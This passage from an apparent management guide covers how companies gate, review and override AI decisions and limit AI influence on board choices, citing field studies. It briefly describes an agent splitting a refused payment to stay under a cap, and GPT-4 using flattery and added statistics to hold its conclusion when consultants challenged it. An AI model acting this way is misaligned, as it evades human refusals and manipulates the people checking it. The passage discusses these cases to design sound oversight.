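The American health insurer Cigna is the best-known example of very fast approvals. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's system let its doctors reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. According to a copy of the article on file with the North Dakota Legislature (2025), the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied roughly 60,000 claims in a month, which would take 20 hours at that speed.

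Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". Cigna (2023) later said that the software only matched procedure codes with diagnosis codes and was "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". It said that it used the process for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, after patients had received them, that these denials made up less than 1% of its claims, and that most patients with a denied claim paid nothing extra.

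Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) described the issue as whether an algorithm, or only a person, can provide the individual review that state law requires. The judge later ruled partly in Cigna's favour, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. The case was still open in August 2026, when the two sides filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

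If Cigna's description is accurate, the software was much simpler than today's AI, and matching codes may not need much judgment. The problem was that the policies, according to the patients' lawsuit, promised a medical director's decision. A company that finds a simple check sufficient should correct its register entry, as in the refund-desk example. A signature that takes 1.2 seconds adds little protection and may mislead the person who receives the decision.

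Reviews that take longer to come back aren't necessarily more careful. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the median time between a submission and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because submissions waited in a longer queue, while reviewers wrote fewer comments. Forcing people to slow down doesn't reliably help either. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists it among several remedies that failed to help people find rare targets. Disabling the "approve" button for two minutes might therefore delay a clerk's decision without making her check more carefully.

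Limiting how many cases each reviewer gets is more useful. If a proper review takes six minutes, 80 hours a month is enough for 800 invoices, or 40 per working day. The company should compare this number with the expected volume before it turns the gate on, and plan for days when the volume is higher.

### When nobody answers

Approvers get ill, take holidays and overlook messages, so every gate needs a default for when no one responds. For payments, the safe default is to hold the money. But a delay may hurt a small supplier that needs the cash, so if the approver hasn't responded several days before the invoice is due, the system should send the request to a named deputy. If the deputy doesn't respond either, the invoice should go on a list that the head of accounts reads daily.

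Claude Code has a similar default. According to Anthropic, the agent asks the user for help after the automated check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. If the agent is running where it can't ask anyone, the process stops.

Yan suggests a short countdown for reversible actions, which go ahead unless the user cancels them before it ends. This could work for archiving a duplicate invoice. It would be a poor choice for a bank transfer, because the payment would go through even if the clerk was away and never saw it. A countdown gives the person an override right rather than an approval gate, so the register should list the decision under "acts within limits".

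Approvals also need to expire. Suppose the clerk approves a payment on Monday and a colleague changes the supplier's bank details on Tuesday. If the payment goes out on Wednesday, it will go to an account the clerk never saw. Hossain and colleagues recommend tying each approval to the exact action and checking again if any detail changes.

Refusals can fail in a similar way. *Let the Agent Do It?* raises the question of what "deny" means when an agent can find another way to do the same thing. If the clerk refuses a $6,000 payment, the agent might try to complete its task by submitting two $3,000 payments, each below the cap. The payments system should therefore block the whole invoice after a refusal until a person reopens it.

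### Single actions or a whole plan

A person can approve the agent's plan before work starts instead of approving each step. People seem to engage more with plans. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single actions. This suggests that users read the plans, but it doesn't prove that they catch more dangerous mistakes, since they may reject many plans because they would prefer a different approach.

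Suppose a supplier raises its prices and 60 of its invoices conflict with old purchase orders. Reviewing them one at a time would take six hours. If the agent proposes to apply the new price list to all 60, a clerk could spend half an hour checking whether the buyer agreed to the list, when it takes effect and which products it covers. She would probably also understand the problem better than if she saw the 60 invoices scattered over a month. But if she approves the wrong price list, she approves up to 60 wrong payments at once.

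A plan also can't cover what the agent finds along the way. In the auditor example from Hossain and colleagues, the original plan was harmless, and the problem began when the agent read the vendor's note. The company should therefore combine plan approval with a gate before any step that can't be undone. In the price-list case, the clerk could approve the plan and then, before the payments go out, review a second request that shows the total amount and any invoice that differs from the plan.

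Approvers should be able to change a proposed action as well as approve or reject it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Amazon's *Bedrock Agents* offers simple confirmation for straightforward actions and a "return of control" that lets a person change the details or add information before the action goes ahead. A clerk who can correct a price list's start date doesn't have to choose between approving a flawed plan and rejecting a mostly good one.

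### How to use 80 hours

Even with a well-designed gate, the company has 200 hours of review work and only 80 hours of staff time to do it. The table shows how it could use those 80 hours, assuming that a clerk who spends six minutes on an invoice catches half the errors and that the company picks invoices at random from the 2,000 conflicting ones.

| Use of the 80 hours | Invoices reviewed | Errors among them | Errors caught |
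|---|---|---|---|
| Rush through all of them, 2.4 minutes each | 2,000 | 80 | 40 if the detection rate stays at 50%; about 11 if it drops to 13.6% |
| Gate fewer invoices, six minutes each | 800 | 32 | 16 |
| Have two clerks check each invoice separately | 400 | 16 | 12 if their mistakes are unrelated |
| Pay everything, then check a sample | 800 | 32 | 16, after the money has left |

*Fewer gates.* Reviewing 800 invoices properly catches more errors than rushing through 2,000 only if reviewers who spend 2.4 minutes per invoice catch fewer than 20% of the errors. That is possible, given Anthropic's results, but the company would have to measure it. The case for fewer gates is much stronger if the company can pick out the riskiest invoices, such as those with the largest price differences.

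Turan's simulation also supports using fewer gates. It assumed a reviewer who was fully reliable for 25 actions and then got worse. Sending every action to review let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending 64% of actions reduced this to 42%. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue and isn't a finding about real people. The main argument against fewer gates is that the other 1,200 invoices still have to be handled. If the agent pays them without review, the company accepts about 48 errors.

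*Sampled review* doesn't delay suppliers, and it gives the company an unbiased estimate of the agent's error rate, which a gate on selected invoices can't provide. It is also good at catching faults that affect many payments. If the agent misreads the decimal comma on 600 invoices, a random sample of one in 20 will include about 30 of them. But a sample can't stop a single bad payment, so it suits errors the company can reverse cheaply. It also doesn't meet a legal requirement that a person decide each case, as in dismissals or loans.

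*A second reviewer* helps less when both reviewers make the same mistakes. Two clerks who each catch half the errors would together catch 75% if their mistakes were unrelated. In practice their mistakes are likely to overlap, because both see the same screen and each may count on the other to be careful. Having two people search together also failed as a remedy in the visual search experiments. Separate reviews seem more promising. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test images into the workload gave no better sensitivity than double screening. The second clerk should therefore decide before seeing the first clerk's answer.

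For the same number of hours, though, reviewing each invoice twice catches fewer errors than reviewing twice as many invoices once. A second reviewer makes the most sense for a few very large payments. Checking the 40 largest conflicting invoices twice would take only eight hours a month.

In *automated review*, software checks the agent's proposed payment before it goes out. Its main advantage is that it doesn't get tired. In Anthropic's test, the blocking rate of an automated check called auto mode stayed flat however long the session lasted. People caught six dangerous commands that auto mode missed, so adding their review would have raised detection from 89% to only 89.6%.

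That result is for dangerous computer commands, so it isn't a reliable guide to the percentages for invoices. If the checker uses the same AI model as the agent, both may misread the same blurred scan. Yan also cites a stress test in which the instructions were deliberately ambiguous and automated permission systems missed some actions that went too far.

Checks based on recorded facts are less prone to misreading but depend on complete records. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks where an agent's data comes from and blocks actions that break the user's instructions. For one agent, the monitor reduced attack runs that ended in harm from 52 to 6 out of 120, while completed legitimate tasks fell only from 104 to 100. But when part of the record was missing and the monitor blocked everything it couldn't verify, the agent completed only 76.7% of legitimate tasks.

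In Yan's experiment, the AI reviewer sent all seven overreach actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. An automated check that refers every doubt to a person stops only the errors that person rejects. Where the rule is clear, the software should block the payment itself, as it already does with duplicate invoice numbers.

The company can combine these options. Suppose ordinary code can settle 1,200 of the 2,000 conflicts, such as rounding differences and price changes that a buyer has already confirmed, and only 12 of those invoices contain errors. The other 800 then contain 68 errors, and the clerks have six minutes for each invoice. At a detection rate of 50%, they would catch 34 errors, compared with 40 if the company spent 200 hours reviewing everything. Errors would be about twice as common in the clerks' queue, at 8.5% instead of 4%, which might help the clerks stay alert.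 This approach depends on the assumption that few of the 1,200 invoices contain errors, so the company should regularly check a random sample of them.

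## Deciding when people may overrule the AI

When an AI system acts within limits, an employee who disagrees with one of its decisions has to override it. Overriding allows people to correct the AI's mistakes, but also to replace good decisions with bad ones. Field experiments suggest that bad overrides can cancel out the benefit of good ones, and that the outcome depends heavily on how a company structures the right to override.

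### What people add, and what they spoil

A store manager may know that the road outside will close next week, but that information isn't in the past sales data used to train an AI system. Such knowledge can be worth money. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026, *The Value of Man in AI + Man*) studied a company whose loan officers decide on small-business loans after seeing an AI model's recommendation. The officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when they gathered and used more soft information, such as an impression of how well the owner runs her shop. They added less where "agency issues" were greater, meaning that their interests differed more from the lender's.

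Managers at a car-parts retailer had the same strengths and weaknesses. According to FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*, the retailer supplies nearly half a million parts, but an average store has room for only about 25,000. A model chooses the parts for each store, and a handful of managers can change its choices. In one product category, they overrode 48% of its recommendations. They probably shouldn't have made about four in five of those overrides, which amounted to 38% of all decisions.

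The managers improved on the model when demand was volatile, because they anticipated changes better. They did worse under pressure from independent store owners, who watched their cash closely and regarded the model as a sales ploy. When managers overrode the model for independent stores, 37% of the changes were downward, compared with 7% for company-owned stores, and many of the parts they left out would probably have sold.

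People also make mistakes when nobody is pressuring them. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which participants gave too little weight to AI predictions, mainly because they overestimated the precision of their own information. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang) examines judges who could overrule an algorithm in bail decisions. When they did, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than chance. The remaining minority's overrides may be worth keeping, but a company that looked only at the average would miss them.

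Researchers doubted human oversight well before the recent experiments. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argued that people mostly cannot provide the protection these policies rely on, and that the policies create a false sense of security. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that humans and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the human alone did better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI alone did better.

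An override right can still pay if most overrides are mistakes. Let *q* be the share of overrides that are right, *G* the average gain from a right one and *H* the average loss from a wrong one. The right to override pays when

*q* × *G* > (1 − *q*) × *H*

At the car-parts retailer, *q* was about 0.21, so for overriding to break even, a correct override had to gain about 3.8 times as much as a wrong one lost. That seems unlikely for brake pads, but much more plausible where a rare correct override prevents a fire or a wrongful dismissal.

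### The vending-machine experiment

A company can raise *q* by changing the rules for overriding. Zhao, Han and colleagues tested this in *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms* (2026) at a Chinese retailer that manages more than 59,000 smart vending machines and about 4,000 products. An AI system decides how much of each product to put in each machine. The researchers randomly divided 553 workers into three groups. One group could not override the system, another could override it freely, and the third could make at most two downward overrides per machine, meaning decisions to stock less of a product than the system chose.

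Free overrides reduced inventory by 1.95%, but they also reduced sales by 1.19%. Limited overrides reduced inventory by 1.28% without harming sales.

Fewer overrides alone don't seem to explain why workers with a limit did less damage. These workers achieved about two-thirds of the inventory reduction that workers without a limit did. If their overrides had been no better, sales should have fallen by about two-thirds as much, or 0.8%. Zhao and colleagues also estimated the effect of the overrides workers actually made, rather than just the effect of having the right to override, and concluded that workers with a limit chose better products to override.

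How much money this makes a company depends on what its stock costs to hold. Suppose a retailer has monthly sales of $10 million, a gross margin of 30%, and $5 million of stock that costs 2% a month to store and finance. Unrestricted overrides would save it about $1,950 a month in holding costs but lose it about $35,700 in gross profit. Limited overrides would save about $1,280 without losing any gross profit. For this retailer, limited overrides are far better than unrestricted ones but barely better than none. The case for limited overrides is stronger when stock spoils within days, as sandwiches do.

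The gains from the limit were largest for experienced workers, for products with high incentives, and for products whose sales were still growing. This fits the idea that people help most when they have relevant knowledge and a reason to use it. Zhao and colleagues also simulated giving different workers different rights, which raised the probability of a sale by a further 9.1%. The policy is untested on real workers, however, and some might resent having fewer rights than a colleague.

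The experiment covered one company and one kind of small, frequent decision. It did not compare a limit of two with a limit of one or five, so a CIO should adopt a limit but not assume that two is the best number.

### Why scarcity can lead to better choices

A worker might doubt the system's quantities for six products in one vending machine. She knows that two of them, snacks that pupils buy, will stop selling because the school next door closes on Friday. Her other four doubts are hunches. If there is no limit on overrides, she can act on all six doubts. If she has only two, she has to rank her doubts, and she will override the quantities for the two snacks.

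A limit on overrides helps only if a reviewer's stronger doubts are right more often than her weaker ones, because the limit gives her no new information. If her confidence is unrelated to her accuracy, the limit reduces good overrides as well as bad ones, and the company might as well not have a limit.

*Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) works out mathematically how someone should use a limited number of overrides over time. In its model, a caseworker for homeless people follows a default rule but may depart from it a fixed number of times. In each period, she sees how much an override would gain, which is often nothing, and decides whether to use one or save it. The best policy is to override only if the gain meets a threshold, which is the expected value of keeping that override for later.

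A manager with one override and two days left should use it today only if the gain exceeds the average gain she can expect tomorrow. Suppose an override gains nothing on half of all days and $200 on the other half. The expected gain tomorrow is $100, so she should take a $200 opportunity today. If an override instead gains $20 on nine in ten days and $820 on the tenth, the threshold is still $100, but she should now pass up a $20 gain and wait for the rare large one. On the last day, she should take any gain, because an unused override is worth nothing.

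If every gain is ten times larger, the threshold is too, so she overrides equally often. How patient she should be therefore depends on how unequal the gains are rather than on their overall size.

The model assumes that she can judge each gain correctly, which real workers can't. Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis. Caseworkers there departed from the usual assignments more often when places in scarce housing had recently become free, which fits the model. They also departed from them more often on Mondays and early in the financial year, but staffing and intake schedules could explain that pattern, and the researchers treat these results as descriptive.

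This is a reason for companies to limit overrides per group of cases that a worker sees together, rather than per month. With a monthly limit, she has to guess which cases will come later. She may use her last override on a trivial case on the 10th and have none left for a serious one on the 29th, or save too many and waste them at the end of the month. The two-per-machine limit resets at each machine, where she can compare the products directly.

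### Screening overrides by their likely quality

A company can also block individual overrides that look poor. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) tested this at Zalando, a European online fashion retailer. An algorithm sets most of Zalando's discounts, but category managers can replace them with larger ones. The managers know about fashion trends that the algorithm's data may not show, but they set the same discount for a product in every country, while the algorithm can vary it by market.

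The first experiment covered nearly 33,000 products in 12 countries. It included only the worse half of the managers' overrides, judged by the forecast profit margin at each price. For a random selection of these products, Zalando blocked the override and kept the algorithm's price for 15 days. This raised prices by 30% and reduced revenue by 60%, but increased profit by 237%. The percentage increase in profit was so large partly because some of these products had been losing money.

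The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries and blocked all overrides in the treatment group for 13 days. Among products with an override, this reduced revenue by 38% and had no clear effect on profit. Blocking the overrides that looked better than the median reduced profit. Blocking the rest seemed to increase profit, but that result was not statistically significant.

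Screening could block a manager when she is most useful, because the forecast may lack the information that led her to override the algorithm. At Zalando the forecast separated better overrides from worse ones on average, but it might fail after a sudden change in fashion. The managers also didn't know about the first experiment. If they learned how the screen worked, they might adjust their prices to get past it. A company could reduce these risks by sending blocked overrides to a colleague rather than discarding them, at least when the amount is large.

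### A banker's final say

Overrides can also change how customers respond to a decision. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) studied this at a large German savings bank that was considering letting customers invest in personal loans. The researchers trained an AI model on about a million past loans to predict which borrowers would default, and it was right 73% of the time on loans outside its training data. Twenty-seven experienced bankers each assessed ten loans, first on their own and then after seeing the AI's risk rating. The bankers had the final say over the advice.

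The bankers' final recommendations matched the AI's in only 70% of cases, so they did use their own judgment. On average, their advice was 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's. With only 27 bankers, that difference could be due to chance, and the true effect could plausibly range from about 8 points worse to 2 points better. The result suggests that the bankers did not cause a large loss in quality, but it is not evidence that they improved the advice.

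The researchers next gave 130 bank customers money to invest in ten of the loans. Customers told that the advice came from a banker working with AI followed it 15.5 percentage points more often than those told that it came from AI alone, and their payoffs were about 45% higher. On the four loans where both groups got the same advice, customers followed it 79% of the time with the banker and 68% without.

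Customers who were told only about the banker followed the advice about as often as those who were told about the banker and the AI. The effect appeared mainly for riskier loans. A further online experiment with 100 people suggested that the reason was emotional trust, rather than a belief that the banker made the advice more accurate.

These customers gained because the advice was fairly good, with both versions right on seven of the ten loans. Yang and colleagues warn against generalising to unreliable AI, where customers may be better off ignoring the advice. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) describes research in which human involvement made people more willing to use automated decisions but made the decisions less accurate. A bank that advertises "a banker checks every recommendation" should therefore know how many errors the banker corrects. Otherwise it is reassuring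 customers without evidence, and they may follow bad advice that they would have questioned from a machine.

### Bonuses and appearances

Employees won't use an override right that costs them money. Kremer, de Véricourt and Nikpayam, of two German business schools, tested this in a laboratory experiment, which the trade publication Workplace Journal covered in *Research shows workers punished for ignoring AI recommendations even when correct* (2025). Decision-makers saw an AI recommendation and either followed it or used their own judgment. Managers then set the decision-makers' bonuses. Sometimes the managers could see all the recommendations, and sometimes only one or none.

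ResponseSource's press release *Workers are punished for ignoring AI advice* reports that managers paid lower bonuses to people who departed from the AI's advice, even when doing so took more effort and led to a better outcome. According to the release, employees who fear this penalty rely on the AI even when they know better. The release gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the penalty, so it is hard to tell how much this would matter in a company. But the incentive is easy to recognise, because employees can blame the AI for a mistake only if they followed its advice.

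Pressure can also lead people to overrule the AI too often. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 remote workers in the US to sort images with the help of AI recommendations. They could win a contract extension based on feedback from a personnel evaluator. When the evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI, workers followed its recommendations less often and performed worse. They seem to have worried about looking dependent on it.

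In one experiment evaluators rewarded agreement with the AI, and in the other workers avoided the AI to make a good impression. The two tasks were quite different, so the results don't contradict each other, and a company could face either problem. Managers who set bonuses should see the quality of a person's decisions but not how often that person agreed with the AI, which may help with both problems. The company still needs the full log for audits and disputes, but can keep it from the people who decide on pay.

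### What counts as a good override

Suppose the AI estimates a 20% chance that a bakery will default on a loan, and the bank lends only when the risk is below 10%. The loan officer has seen the bakery's signed two-year contract to supply a hotel, which the AI's data did not include, and reasonably puts the risk at 5%. She overrides the refusal. Six months later the hotel burns down and the bakery defaults.

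Her decision was still good. If she approves 20 such loans, one will probably default, and a manager who punishes her for that one will teach her to stop using what she knows. A colleague who overrides a refusal as a favor to a friend, with no new evidence, has made a bad decision even if the friend repays the loan in full.

Judging overrides by their results would also push officers towards refusing loans. If an officer overrides a refusal and the borrower defaults, the bank sees the default, but if she overrides an approval, the bank never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. An officer who wants to avoid blame will therefore override approvals but not refusals.

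It is fairer to have the officer record her evidence and reason when she overrides the AI. Later, a reviewer who doesn't know what happened to the loan can judge whether a competent colleague could have reached the same conclusion from the same facts. The bank should apply the same review to some of the decisions in which officers accepted the AI's advice, or accepting it will remain the safer choice.

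Results matter over many cases. If an officer makes 200 overrides, each with an estimated 5% risk of default, about ten loans should default. If 36 do, she is probably misjudging her evidence, however sensible each reason sounds. *When Should Your Team Override AI?* (Atanassova, Khan and Khan, 2026) defines "override accuracy" as how often reversals are correct. This measure is therefore more useful for a large group of decisions than for a single one.

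### Choosing a policy

The decision owner can choose among four policies for each entry in the register.

| Policy | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Free overrides | People regularly know things the system doesn't, and their overrides have improved results | Bias, noise and outside pressure |
| Limited overrides | One person sees many similar cases together and can rank her doubts | A real fault may affect more cases than the limit allows |
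| Overrides with a reason | Cases are few and important, and someone can check the evidence | Agreeing with the AI takes less work than correcting it |
| No overrides | Overrides have made results worse, and the AI's errors are small and reversible | Nobody corrects the system when conditions change |

None of the experiments above isolated the effect of requiring employees to give a reason for an override, so the case for this rule rests on judgment. A written reason lets others review the override and probably discourages some overrides based on hunches, but having to write one also discourages busy employees from making correct overrides. One sentence and a link to the evidence should be enough, since a two-page form would stop employees with a backlog from overriding the AI at all.

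A limit on overrides needs an exception for system faults. If the algorithm has failed to account for a public holiday, a vending worker may have to correct 30 products in one machine. She should be able to report the fault once and have someone suspend the algorithm for the affected machines, without using any of her overrides.

Companies may be quick to restrict overrides when they see that employees often overrule the AI. Managers at Amazon's warehouses ignored a staffing system's recommendations because they thought it lacked context, according to BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*, which drew on reporting by Business Insider. They complained that the system moved workers out of areas that needed extra help and did not account for individual strengths. Amazon responded that this reflected the limited experience of a few managers, and it reportedly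 plans stricter controls to reduce manual overrides.

Managers may override the system often because they know which areas are urgent or because they are mostly protecting their own teams, and the number of overrides doesn't show which. Stricter controls would waste the managers' knowledge in the first case and help in the second. Amazon has enough warehouses to find out by introducing the controls in some of them at random and comparing the results. A company with ten workers can't learn much from such a trial. It would do better to require a reason for each override for a few months and check whether the reasons contain facts the system could not have known.

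### Overrides that nobody may ration

A limit on overrides works because it makes people drop their weaker doubts, which is the wrong effect for safety. If stopping a production line costs $2,000 and an accident would cost $1 million, not counting injuries, a worker should stop the line whenever she thinks the chance of an accident is above 0.2%. At that level of risk, 499 out of 500 stops will turn out to be unnecessary, but the risk still justifies every one. A worker allowed only two stops a week would save them for dangers she was sure of.

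People should therefore be able to make a safety stop without giving a reason beforehand, and stops should never count against anyone's bonus or productivity target. The company can be stricter about restarting the line, for instance by requiring an engineer's approval, because waiting a little longer to restart is usually safe. If false alarms become expensive, the company should improve the sensors or the training rather than cap the number of stops.

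A company also may not ration human intervention that the law requires. If a bank has set aside enough of its officers' time for 20 reviews a week, the 21st applicant who is legally entitled to a review must still get one, and the bank has to find another officer to do it. Limiting how many AI decisions officers may change would be just as bad, because an officer who has reached the limit no longer has the authority to change the next decision.

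## Limiting AI's influence on strategic decisions

When a board votes on an acquisition, any useful limit on AI has to apply before the vote, to the options, facts and forecasts that reach the directors. Approval gates and override rights add little because the directors already make the decision themselves, and a spending cap has no effect on an AI system that doesn't spend money.

Suppose a retailer asks an AI system which of its 12 national markets to leave. If the system ranks the markets by last year's profit, a country where the retailer has just opened stores will look like one to leave, and the board may never discuss whether profit was the right measure. An AI system drafting a budget may start from last year's spending, so a department that wasted money keeps the same funding unless someone objects. In both cases a person approves the decision, and the approval log doesn't show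 how the AI influenced it.

### Meta's agent for its chief executive

On 22 March 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was building an AI agent to help him run the company. This press report is the only source for the story, and it describes an internal prototype. According to TechTarget's *What CIOs need to know about Meta's proposed CEO AI agent*, the agent retrieves information that Zuckerberg would otherwise get through a chain of people, and it doesn't make decisions.

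A decision register would list such an agent as "informs", but it could still strongly influence the decision. A chief executive who asks five managers about a failing product gets five selections of the facts and may notice where they conflict, while an agent gives him only one. Managers also hide bad news, so the agent's selection may sometimes be more accurate. To check, he would have to keep asking some of the managers himself.

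An agent like this also needs access to almost everything its user can read. Jack Nelson, the security chief and deputy legal counsel at the software company Ivanti, told TechTarget that a chief executive's inbox may contain legally privileged advice and information covered by confidentiality agreements or securities rules.

### When consultants challenged the AI

An experienced executive might expect to expose a bad recommendation by questioning it. Randazzo and colleagues (2026) studied what happened when management consultants at Boston Consulting Group tried this with GPT-4. The 72 consultants analysed a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommended one for investment, according to Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in the model's replies.

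When consultants asked the model to justify an answer, its replies first added statistics that supported that answer. When they pressed further, the replies contained apologies, flattery and promises of transparency, but the conclusion stayed the same. After more questions, the replies used a wider mix of appeals to credibility, logic and rapport. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the model produced large amounts of unrequested data and analysis. A finance director who asks why a forecast is so high and receives four new tables may easily mistake them for an answer.

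Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, counts 244 consultants, perhaps because only some of them challenged the model. State of AI, an online research summary, reports that the researchers deliberately chose a task beyond GPT-4's abilities. The study is therefore most relevant when the AI is likely to be wrong. Conversation logs also can't show how many consultants would have chosen differently if the replies had been neutral.

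There is stronger evidence that AI can worsen consultants' judgment. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a randomised trial with 758 BCG consultants in which using AI on tasks beyond its capabilities reduced the quality of their judgment by 19 percentage points. Current models can do many tasks that GPT-4 could not, and they may respond differently when challenged. A CIO can check this with little effort by giving the approved model ten old strategy papers with a known error in each, disputing the error, and counting how often the model corrects it.

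### Explanations that discourage disagreement

A written explanation can make people less likely to correct the AI. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Narrative AI Advantage?* with MIT Solve, a programme that funds social ventures. They asked 228 people (72 experts, the rest students or recent graduates) to pass or fail 48 entries randomly selected from the 531 in a health competition. The screeners had two and a half minutes per entry, and each worked under two of three conditions: without AI, with GPT-4's recommendation alone, or with the recommendation and a written rationale.

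Screeners without AI made the decision GPT-4 recommended 54% of the time. Agreement was 73% among screeners who saw only the recommendation and 75% among those who also read its rationale. The rationale mattered most when GPT-4 advised rejecting an entry on subjective grounds, such as its overall quality. Screeners without AI passed 76% of those entries, compared with about 56% for those who saw only the recommendation and 45% for those who also read the rationale. GPT-4 influenced experts and students about equally.

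Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a newer version of the paper, in which bare recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with explanations did not. With explanations, screeners rejected more ventures that an expert panel would have passed and made fewer "productive overrides", in which a person recognises a wrong recommendation and departs from it. In a conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), screeners did better with either kind of AI help than with none. But there, too, explanations increased compliance with the AI's recommendations without leading to better decisions than bare recommendations did.

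Some of the extra rejections came from the confidence threshold that Lane and colleagues chose. The organisers wanted to eliminate more than half of the entries, so the researchers set the threshold at a level where GPT-4 passed only 20 of the 48. A company that asks AI to shortlist acquisition targets makes a similar choice, and its board should know who decided how strict the AI would be.

A newer model would probably give better recommendations than GPT-4, but it might also write more convincing rationales for its remaining mistakes. Directors usually have days to read a board paper, and they know their company. According to the technology consultancy Okoone, the researchers want separate tests of later-stage decisions, where people have more information and more reason to check it. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) suggests withholding rationales during screening. That could work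 for a first pass through 500 start-ups, but a board can't responsibly spend €70 million on a recommendation that comes without reasons.

### Forecasts of Nvidia's share price

AI can also change the forecasts in a strategic paper. *Research* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025), a Harvard Business Review article, describes an experiment with nearly 300 managers and executives. Each participant saw a chart of the steep rise in Nvidia's share price and privately forecast the price a month ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned some participants to discuss the share in small groups and the others to consult ChatGPT alone. Afterwards, everyone forecast the price again.

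*AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that people who consulted ChatGPT raised their forecasts by $5.11 on average, while those who discussed theirs in groups lowered them by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT users' revised forecasts had proved less accurate than their original ones, while the groups' had proved more accurate. ChatGPT users also gave more forecasts with decimals, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence.

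The experiment used only one share, and if Nvidia's price had soared that month, the optimists might have looked right. It also used a version of ChatGPT without live market data, a weakness that current tools remove by looking up recent news. The researchers sensibly recommend combining AI with human discussion, but neither group did both.

One likely cause of the optimism is that language models forecast that recent trends will continue. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) found this pattern even though individual shares' returns tend to reverse. They also found that the models' forecast ranges were too narrow. Better prompts reduced the problem only modestly, according to *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (Markus' Academy, 2026).

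AI forecasts aren't always more optimistic than human ones, though. *Can ChatGPT reduce human financial analysts' optimistic biases?* (2024) found that ChatGPT could correct human analysts' optimism about large Chinese companies. But Boing Boing's *Harvard* describes another comparison, in which ChatGPT's price forecasts for about 5,000 Chinese companies were 12.5% higher than those of the Chinese model DeepSeek, and its errors were 13% larger. ChatGPT's training data apparently included little of the negative coverage in Chinese media. A company that wants to buy a business abroad should therefore give the model local sources, and could run the same forecast on two models from different countries.

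### Five rules for strategic papers

Decision-makers can record their own judgment before they see the AI's. Several of the MIT Solve screeners wanted to form an opinion first, although this would take more time. Recording a judgment isn't enough on its own, since the executives in the Nvidia experiment had all recorded a forecast first and ChatGPT still influenced them. The main benefit of the record is that colleagues can see how much someone's judgment changed and ask why.

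Researchers are studying how leaders revise their answers after AI advice, in a trial listed on the AEA RCT Registry, a register of planned economics experiments. They had recruited 94 of the intended 200 participants by 15 August 2026, when they extended the trial to 1 September. The results won't show whether this rule works, because both groups answer before seeing the AI's advice in the case used to compare them. The results should show whether leaders who have already received AI advice follow it more readily the next time.

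*Requiring sources and at least one rejected option.* A source lets a director check a claim outside the chat, which Walsh also advises. The source should be an original document, such as a contract or a set of accounts, because an internal summary may come from AI. The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI ‘workslop’ is rotting companies from the inside* describes an argument that poor AI output gradually degrades the knowledge a company relies on, but notes that no controlled study has tested it.

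Requiring the paper to give a rejected option a full page brings back an alternative that the AI or the project team dropped. An author can get around this rule by choosing a hopeless alternative that makes the favourite look good. It is safer to let a director who didn't work on the paper choose the option.

*Have someone argue the opposite case.* This rule has the best experimental support. *Evaluating the False Trust* (2026) found that a model's reasoning and after-the-fact explanations made users more likely to accept its answers, whether right or wrong. Users got better at telling right answers from wrong ones only when they saw arguments both for and against an answer. AI can draft the opposing case, but a person should present it, so that directors can question someone who knows the company. That person's bonus shouldn't depend on the deal. Walsh also recommends "judge agents", AI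 systems that criticise another system's output. These are inexpensive to try and should preferably use a different model from the one that drafted the paper.

*Board papers should disclose AI use.* Yang, Allen and colleagues found in *GPT in the Loop* that managers at a leading consulting firm couldn't recognise GPT-assisted content when nobody told them its source. Directors are unlikely to do much better. But disclosure doesn't remove AI's influence: the MIT Solve screeners knew that their advice came from AI and still followed it. The disclosure should therefore identify the affected parts of the paper, because a general statement such as "We used AI to prepare this document" doesn't show directors what to check.

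Barring AI from the final vote is the easiest rule to follow and probably the least effective, because most of AI's influence comes before the vote. But it does keep the decision with people who can be held accountable for it. The board also has to decide whether the rule covers a director who asks a chatbot beforehand how to vote.

### What the CIO can impose

The CIO controls the tools and data behind a board paper, but usually can't refuse the paper itself.

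| Rule | What the CIO can impose | What needs the chief executive or the board |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment first | Lock the AI's draft until each reviewer has entered an estimate | Require executives to take the estimate seriously |
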